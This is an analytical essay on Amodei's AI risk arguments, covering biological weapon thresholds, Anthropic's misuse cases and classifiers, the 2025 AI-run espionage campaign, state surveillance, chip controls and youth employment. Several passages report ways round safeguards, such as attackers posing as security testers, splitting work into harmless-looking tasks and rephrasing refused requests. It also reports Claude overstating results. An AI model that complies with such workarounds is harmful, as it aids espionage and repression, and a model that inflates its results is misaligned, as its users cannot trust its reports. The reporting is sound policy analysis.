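In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain". This doesn't contradict Amodei's claim about doubling or tripling, which was about less skilled people. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. It thought the model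 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere.

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it defines in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on its tests of those models. A model reaches the lower threshold, *CB-1*, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher, *CB-2*, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the policy, a basic background means something like an undergraduate science degree, and the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage.

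CB-1 roughly matches the case of Amodei's disturbed loner, at least if the loner has some scientific education. CB-2 covers threats that no one has yet built. Amodei's most extreme example is *mirror life*, organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of the normal ones. He fears that nothing on Earth could digest them and that they might crowd out other living things, though he thinks only an AI far more capable than today's could speed up their creation.

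In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, it also treated that model as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had still not reached CB-2. So by Anthropic's account its models already have the ability Amodei was most worried about in January, and the public's protection depends on the safeguards around them. The laboratory trial is a reason to suspect that this account exaggerates what a beginner could achieve, but a safety threshold should err towards overstating the risk.

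The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came partly from an exercise with experts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth metals. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the second. Graders estimated that work done with the model in those 16 hours, or two working days, would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

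These are opinions about what would have happened without AI, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it. The quality of the work is also somewhat reassuring, since no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. A model with these weaknesses speeds up reading and calculation but doesn't replace an expert who knows which ideas will fail.

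Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have counted as reaching it. Each model does slightly better than the last, and the company decides the improvement isn't enough. He is "not convinced" that this method will catch a sudden jump before it happens.

His doubt is well founded, because a jump can happen without a new model. The teams in the exercise had trouble with the tools and products around the model, and Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that limit these systems. If that happened after a release, a model that had passed its tests could become more dangerous without changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company also revised the higher threshold earlier in the year. A revision may be an improvement, but it is harder to hold a company to a threshold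 that it can change itself.

### Five cases among Anthropic's users

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which Claude was used in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no other company had publicly described such uses before. The cases are in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| What the user was working on | How the safeguards performed |
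|---|---|
| A grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked the requests, and the platform's developer began sending such requests to other companies' models |
| Several weeks of planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the user relied on two of Anthropic's weakest |
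| A grant application on how viruses in the smallpox family evade immunity | The classifier did not block it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and a program for designing new ones, with painkillers as a stated aim | The classifier let most of it through, by design |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The classifier let most of it through, by design |

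All of these users were working scientists, not disturbed loners. Several had state support, and all evaded Anthropic's ban on use in their countries. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It describes Claude's contribution in the bird flu case as mainly clerical and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

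Others have used stronger words. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication and called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Amodei also used stronger words on CBS that weekend. In the Chinese transcript by 龙, he says the publication was about the use of AI models to build biological weapons, and that he reads reports of such attempts every morning. Those daily reports may well contain clearer cases, but the published cases show research that could help a weapons programme, done by people whose purpose Anthropic says it doesn't know.

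The cases therefore give little direct support to Amodei's argument about individuals, but they don't refute it either. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and a beginner who openly asks for a weapon would probably be refused and so not appear among them. Anthropic points out that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, since a skilled one can make a dangerous project look like ordinary research. Some researchers may not know the real aim of their project themselves. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

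The cases are better evidence about safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya work in May, but the operator returned within days. The classifiers worked in the area Anthropic built them to cover, but the toxin cases show how much useful and possibly dangerous work falls outside it.

### How classifiers work and what they cost biologists

A *safety classifier* is a separate program that reads a model's requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Companies use one in addition to training the model to refuse, because users keep finding *jailbreaks*, ways of wording or arranging a request that get round that training. Anthropic first switched on stronger protections against weapons-related help in 2025, for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution.

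To build a classifier, Anthropic's staff write rules about which content to allow and which to block. They use the rules to produce examples, then train a small AI model on the examples to sort new material in the same way. When the classifier for Fable 5 flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. Amodei puts the cost of running classifiers at close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

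The greater burden falls on people with harmless questions. Suppose a million biology requests include 10 dangerous ones, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It will stop nearly all of the 10, but it will also block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,000 for each dangerous one. Loosening the classifier would let many of those harmless requests through, but also more dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately includes a safety margin, so it blocks some requests it thinks are very likely harmless.

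That margin was very wide when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Anthropic blocked almost all biology on it because improving the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, including programmers, so it is a very poor guide to how often biologists were blocked, which must have been almost every time they asked about their work.

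In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a careful bet. The retraining mostly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and it gave doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic admitted that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", the work that Amodei's medical forecast depends on.

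Besides the complaints from biology students, Amodei faces almost daily mockery on social media. In the Chinese transcript of the September interview, he replies that he would rather be mocked than wake up to find that someone had used Claude to kill people. That priority is reasonable, but mockery is the least of the harms that blocking can cause. If a block delays a useful drug, patients may die waiting for it, and no one will be able to trace their deaths to a classifier.

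Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem. In the toxin cases, the same request could help make a painkiller or a poison, depending on what the scientist intended. Anthropic concludes that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and it wants to check who is asking as well as what they ask.

That is the purpose of Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for it through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Amodei's argument about motive and ability supports this approach, because established scientists already have much of the skill but rarely want to do harm. The approach would work well against a loner with no laboratory, but less well against someone like the users in the five cases, who had real scientific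 jobs. It could also shut out honest researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic isn't satisfied with its filters for the general public, and by the end of November it had paused general release of new frontier models until the filters improve.

No company can solve the problem with its own safeguards. The developer of the platform the chikungunya researchers used tested whether requests that Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model instead, and counted the test as failed if they reached Claude. Some AI companies have no such classifiers, and Amodei fears that others will drop theirs to save money. He thinks the time for a law aimed specifically at biological weapons "may be approaching soon". He also thinks this is one of the few areas where even rival governments might agree, since dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks either.

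## Misuse by states and the case of AI-run cyber-espionage

The phrase "nation-states" in the Nasdaq speech covered states that misuse AI against other countries and those that misuse it against their own people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that people should worry about AI being used to seize power, "likely substantially more so" than about individuals using it to destroy.

Abroad, Amodei fears that one state's military could control a "country of geniuses", his term for powerful AI, while its rivals have nothing comparable. He compares the result to a war between humans and mice. Cyber-espionage is a much smaller version of this problem, and it is already happening. He considers cyberattacks less dangerous than biological ones because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

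At home, his argument is about the people a dictator needs. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse inhumane orders, and AI systems might not. He names four tools that worry him most:

- armed drones that choose their own targets;
- surveillance that could read everyone's messages and list those who disagree with the government;
- propaganda from an AI companion that has known its user for years;
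- a strategic adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

Suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 officers, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to 10, the chance rises to about 90%. Real officers influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller, but the example explains why Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button".

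### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a state-linked AI attack. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run software. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

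Anthropic blamed the attacks on a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins but gave no exact number. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

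The attackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each intrusion into small tasks for many copies of Claude. They pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and each task looked harmless by itself. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, while people approved the main steps. The deception worked until the attack's persistence triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

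Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

If the estimate is right, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude's output often overstated its results. It included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check it. The estimate also measures only labour. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without AI, so the case can't be used to measure how much AI added to the group's capabilities.

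### What outsiders disputed

Several security researchers doubted the claim about autonomy. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new.

Beaumont's point fits Anthropic's account that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic thinks this makes the case more worrying, since less experienced groups could get the same tools and let AI operate them. The inference is reasonable, but it makes the attack important for its cost and speed rather than its technique.

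Researchers also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file names that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders had little to check. Anthropic also corrected the public summary a day after it came out, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

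The attribution to China is also hard to check. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it but published little of the evidence. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Its entry appears to draw on Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to Anthropic's motive for publishing its account of the attack. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, quotes his charge that people who want "regulatory capture" were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun is not a security researcher, and he also had an interest, since Meta gave away open models at the time. Claude isn't an open model, so the attack gives little direct reason to restrict those that are. But Anthropic's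 motive doesn't settle whether its account is accurate.

### State-linked cases in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the method had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Its report included cases of espionage, domestic surveillance and weapons development, some more strongly linked to a government than others.

| Case | What Claude was used for | Anthropic's judgement about the state link |
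|---|---|---|
| Espionage against Ukraine and European governments | Phishing, theft of data, and rebuilding malware that security products had detected | Consistent with Russian state espionage |
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Choosing people to approach and writing to them in Syrian Arabic | Fits the priorities of Chinese state security; low confidence that a contractor was responsible |
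| "Stability maintenance" in China | Reports on dissidents and people likely to file complaints | Linked to local police and state security bodies |
| Surveillance of Iranians | Software for identifying and profiling people | High confidence in a link to domestic security bodies |
| Interception of phone traffic in Mali | Designing and programming the system | Probably a consultant working with state intelligence |
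| A swarm of armed drones | Writing and testing control software | A Russia-based freelance team, not a state entity |

The Russian case is the closest successor to the 2025 campaign. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the operation "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure counts organisations targeted, including some that may have appeared only in the attackers' plans. Anthropic reports that the attackers took email records from at least eight. Microsoft had described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July, which gives the case some outside support, and Anthropic published indicators of compromise this time. This makes Tentler's doubt about whether attackers can get such work out of a model harder to maintain, although most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic.

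The newer cases also make attribution harder. Anthropic says sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an attack. Two operators in a group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates at a Chinese university. In 2025, Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. If students can now produce work that looks like a government's, that description is weaker evidence that a government was involved. Anthropic may have had other evidence about GTG-1002, but readers can't assess it.

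More autonomy also does not necessarily mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. AI mostly made attacks cheaper, so organisations that might previously have been too much trouble became worth attacking.

The surveillance cases support Amodei's argument about staff more directly than the espionage case does. A Chinese unit that collected intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts, but according to Anthropic, it had shrunk to a single office that used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. At the operator's request, the part that writes a dossier on any phone number did not require a warrant.

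Claude's safeguards stopped only some of this work. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a "stability maintenance" report but gave usable guidance after the user rephrased the request. The guidance named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In Mali, Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system ran on local models and could continue without Claude.

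These governments mostly watched the same dissidents and minorities as before, and people still had to detain or question anyone the software identified. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that AI makes existing repression easier than that it makes a regime impossible to overthrow.

The drone case comes closest to the weapons in Amodei's essay. The team designed software that could select a target, including a person, and order a detonation without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that the swarm flew.

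States also use models that Anthropic can't monitor. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported malware that used Qwen, an open Chinese model, to write its commands. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence.

### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Anthropic argues in its 2025 report that it should keep releasing models that can carry out such attacks because the same abilities are crucial for defence. It notes that its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the attack. That was useful, but they began investigating after the break-ins.

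Better evidence comes from a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025. Teams built AI systems to search widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software.

Attackers can use the same skill. The Chinese group with the two undergraduates had a system that found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for every user of the software, while an attacker can exploit it only until someone else notices it. This favours defenders as long as people install fixes promptly. If 10,000 organisations use a program and 95% install the fix within a month, 500 are still exposed at the end of that month.

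AI also weakens some older defences. Security products often detect malware by features found in earlier attacks, so attackers used to lose time whenever a product began detecting their tools. In the Russian case, AI agents checked whether products detected the malware and rebuilt it until none did. Amodei's relative optimism about cyber defence is plausible for software that its makers can search for flaws and repair, but less so for organisations that rely on recognising old attacks.

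### The argument that democracies must lead

Amodei concludes that democracies must stay ahead of dictatorships in AI. He thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend against drone armies, cyberattacks or propaganda run by powerful AI. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so a small lead might become impossible to overcome. He doesn't trust nuclear weapons to prevent conquest, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches.

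In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War Marines, and a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips and the machines for making them, and denies both to adversaries. He supports tighter US export controls on China and calls two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. In January he had called blocking sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China perhaps "the most important single action we can take". He likened selling China chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

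Even a very large advantage in chips gives the United States a fairly short lead over China, because the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose China has a tenth of the computing power that American developers have, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year. China would then reach each level of ability about log 10 / log 3, or 2.1 years, after the United States. A three-year gap would require American developers to have 27 times as much computing power as China.

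Copying can shorten the delay further through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers and lets a developer skip some of the expensive work. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, and that operators affiliated with Alibaba sent it nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak. In the same week, the FBI and the US electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agencies jointly accused Chinese companies of a "systematic" effort to copy American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in restricting them, but the agencies' warning also supports its accusation.

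A democratic lead would do more to prevent conquest than to prevent repression. Amodei concedes that rival powers with powerful AI could be unable to defeat one another and still oppress their own people. The surveillance cases suggest that a regime doesn't need the best models to oppress its people. Mali is not a leading AI power, and its surveillance system ran on local models. Chip controls could limit how much surveillance a government can run at once, but they can't take away models it already has.

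### The race he warns of

The main objection is that trying to stay ahead makes the race more dangerous. One critical response to the January essay is titled *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to hurry, even with no wish to attack anyone. Each side could then treat the other's precautions as proof of hostile intent.

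UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* adds that Amodei treats the commercial race as inevitable, when leaders like him choose to run it. The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic chose to build frontier models, and its success gives rivals a reason to move faster. But the company can't end the race by leaving it, because its competitors would remain.

Amodei replied in January that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped, and that nobody had a way to enforce an agreement. He proposed chip controls as a partial solution, which he said would delay dictatorships and give democracies time to develop AI more carefully while staying ahead.

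By September he was more hopeful about slowing down. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he says that "an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is roughly the delay in the hypothetical calculation, so his two policies could be compatible. But if democracies use two years of their lead to slow down, their rivals catch up and the military advantage he wants disappears. Chip controls can allow a limited delay, but a longer one would need an agreement with China or some way to make China slow down too.

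Under his June proposal, the coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world belonged. One of those standards is rejecting AI-powered repression. To join, China's leaders would have to give up a method of rule they already use, so access to chips might not be enough to persuade them.

### Limits on his own government

Democracies come second on Amodei's list of those who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He supports using AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". In January he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people entirely. He was less strict about fully autonomous weapons, which he thinks democracies may need against foreign enemies.

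His June essay makes more specific proposals. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, ideally including by the police, and put those used abroad under the authority of courts and senior commanders, perhaps through an off switch. He would also stop the US government from buying data that people have given to private companies and analysing it in bulk. AI makes that restriction more urgent, because a government could already collect much of the information but lacked the staff to go through it.

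Anthropic had faced a dispute over these limits in its contracts before Amodei wrote that essay. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that the company allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to the surveillance on principle, but his main objection to the weapons was that current models weren't reliable enough. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that label in court.

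Anthropic's refusal put its government business at risk, which is good evidence that the company meant what it said, but weaker evidence that such limits would work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours, though it said the agreement included similar protections. A company's contract can restrict only the use of its own models, which is a strong reason to put the limits into law, as Amodei proposes.

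His two exceptions also don't cover many government uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, written before the dispute, points to Anthropic's defence contract, worth up to $200 million, and its partnership with Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to find migrants. The Decoder accepts that this doesn't fundamentally contradict Amodei's limits, but argues that his products could still strengthen autocracy at home. A search for particular people may not count as mass surveillance, even if AI makes it easy to repeat for thousands of them.

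## Economic disruption and the case of entry-level office jobs

At Nasdaq, Amodei mentioned economic disruption without giving a number. His best-known estimate is from May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20%. These are office jobs for people with little experience, such as junior analyst, paralegal or customer service agent.

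### The forecast and its wording

*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei repeated the warning throughout 2025. He made it again in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos and, a week later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports the January forecast as saying that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. But in the wording that Axios quotes from the essay, AI "will disrupt" half of those jobs within that time.

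"Will" is stronger than the "could" of 2025, but "disrupt" is weaker than "eliminate". A junior accountant who now spends the day checking an AI's spreadsheets has had their job disrupted but not eliminated. If any large change in the work counts as disruption, the forecast may come true fairly soon without anyone losing a job. The stricter reading, which counts only lost jobs, is more useful to test because people fear losing their jobs and statisticians can count job losses.

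The deadline has also moved eight months later. The May 2025 forecast of one to five years covered May 2026 to May 2030, while the January 2026 version covers January 2027 to January 2031. The early end of the original range has passed without half of these jobs disappearing.

In May 2026, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei sounded more hopeful. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive. But he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause "this big disruption." Lichtenberg thinks Amodei had either changed his mind or found that pessimism had become a political liability. In the exchange Lichtenberg reports, Amodei neither withdrew the forecast nor gave a new number, so his remarks are probably best read as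 a change of emphasis.

### Why he expects AI to differ from earlier automation

Earlier machines mostly took over one kind of work at a time, and people moved to other kinds. Amodei doubts that people will be able to move as easily with AI, partly because it is advancing so quickly. Retraining takes years, and in January he thought AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years. He expects businesses to take longer than that to adopt it, which is why, in Kahn's account, he forecasts the loss of only half of entry-level office jobs in five years.

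In early 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found that this had largely come true inside Anthropic, but that the share in most other businesses was 20 to 40% a year later. Amodei was roughly right about what AI could do, but he expected widespread use much too early. A forecast about jobs depends on both AI's capabilities and how widely people use it.

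He also points to the breadth of what AI can do. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so if a machine took over only one of these fields, its junior workers could move to the other two. But AI is arriving in all three at once, and it may also be able to do the new jobs that would normally appear. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the commentator saanyaojha summarises Amodei's view as AI being "a general labor substitute".

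Finally, Amodei expects AI to outperform less able workers first, then more able ones. Coding models went from mediocre to very strong, and he sees the same progress starting across office work. He fears that this could create an underclass of people who are unemployed or badly paid because AI outcompetes them at thinking in general. This doesn't quite explain why the young would suffer first, since a 22-year-old can be talented but inexperienced. A better explanation is that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what graduates bring to a first job, and worse at knowledge that comes only from practice. If so, AI is making it harder for young people to get the jobs where they would learn what it can't yet do.

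### A 19% gap in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested this on records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over, using ratings that other researchers produced with help from GPT-4.

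From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues express this as a 19% gap, which means that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is that far below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap does not mean that 19% of jobs were lost.

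Suppose each side starts with 1,000 young workers. The exposed side shrinks to 890 and the other grows to 1,100. To keep pace, the exposed side would also need 1,100, so it is 210 short, and 210/1,100 is 19%. But it has lost only 110 jobs, or 11%, and the two sides together have gone from 2,000 jobs to 1,990, a fall of 0.5%. Very different events can produce the same gap:

| What happens to two groups of 1,000 workers | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Gap | Change in total jobs |
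|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly what the payrolls show | 890 | 1,100 | 19% | −10 |
| Exposed jobs hold steady while the others grow | 1,000 | 1,235 | 19% | +235 |
| 105 people choose less exposed jobs instead | 895 | 1,105 | 19% | 0 |
| Exposed jobs shrink while the others hold steady | 810 | 1,000 | 19% | −190 |

The exposed group loses 19% of its jobs only in the last row. The third row looks a lot like the payroll figures, even though nobody in it is out of work. Someone who trains as a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other. Switching probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2% while employment grew in every older age group.

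Either way, the fall is far less than half. If employment in the exposed occupations kept falling by 11% every 43 months, it would take about 21 years to halve. For Amodei's forecast to come true, the fall would have to speed up sharply as AI improves, and there is little sign of that yet. The gap reached 15% in the first 32 months and grew by 4 more points in the next 11 months, a slightly slower pace, though small revisions to the data could reverse that comparison.

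Other details fit his account better. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This comparison relies on Anthropic's own classification of how people use Claude, so it isn't fully independent of the company.

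Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They found that exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against rising rates as the explanation. Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentives to hire young people, who may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. However, the gap in the ADP records persists after adjusting for remote work. The timing is a bigger problem for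 the AI explanation. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people in the US and UK from 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, and few employers could have changed their hiring within a month.

### Hiring in France, Canada and American offices

France has a similar pattern, and its data also include how many people left their jobs. In *Generative AI*, published by the French central bank in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared official hiring and departure records with a survey of how firms use AI. The records ran from January 2019 to March 2026 and, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), covered more than 1,500 occupations. A language model rated how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, so errors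 in its ratings would affect the results.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. The drop in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

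The fall in departures cancels most of the fall in hiring. If employers in an exposed occupation used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, they would now hire 72 and lose 77. The number of young employees would fall by 5 a year, rather than the 28 it would fall by if departures had not changed. This fits Bergeaud and colleagues' finding that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Fewer vacancies are still bad for new graduates, but hiring and departures could also both fall in an ordinary slowdown, when people stay in their jobs. The hiring figures also cover only permanent contracts, so they leave out young people who found temporary work instead.

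Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame for falling youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects young people generally, such as a weak economy. In France, hiring fell much less in the occupations least exposed to AI than in the most exposed, which suggests that AI may be a cause there. The Canadian result doesn't refute the French one, but it is a good reason not to blame AI for every difficult job search.

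The largest number in the debate, 1.5 million missing American white-collar jobs, comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that the report extends the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present. That trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, but there are actually about 31.9 million. The report attributes the shortfall to people who were never hired, not to layoffs.

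The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected jobs, and it depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. If that trend were too high by half a percentage point a year, the error over seven years would account for more than a million of the missing jobs. But white-collar employment has also fallen in absolute terms, by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

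It also reports that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, with almost no change across the whole economy. This is suggestive but small, and advertisements are a weak guide to hiring because AI makes it easier to post jobs that employers have little intention of filling.

IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own research similarly found slower hiring of young workers in March but little displacement overall. These findings are much milder than Amodei's forecast for jobs, which is some evidence that the company's researchers aren't simply repeating his views.

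### Whether cheaper work creates more work

Amodei's hopeful argument in May was the *Jevons paradox*. In the 19th century, the British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal in total, because steam power became cheaper and they used far more of it. Amodei credited the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok with similar recent arguments. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive and legal advice much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the world needs more lawyers.

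The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers react to price. If workers become ten times as productive, the price falls to a tenth and *e* is constant, customers buy 10*ᵉ* times as much, and the work needs 10*ᵉ*⁻¹ times as many people. Employment stays the same if *e* is 1, doubles if it is 1.3, and halves if it is 0.7. Amodei's forecast and the optimists' reply could therefore both be right for different kinds of office work, since people might want ten times as much software but are unlikely to want ten times as many tax returns.

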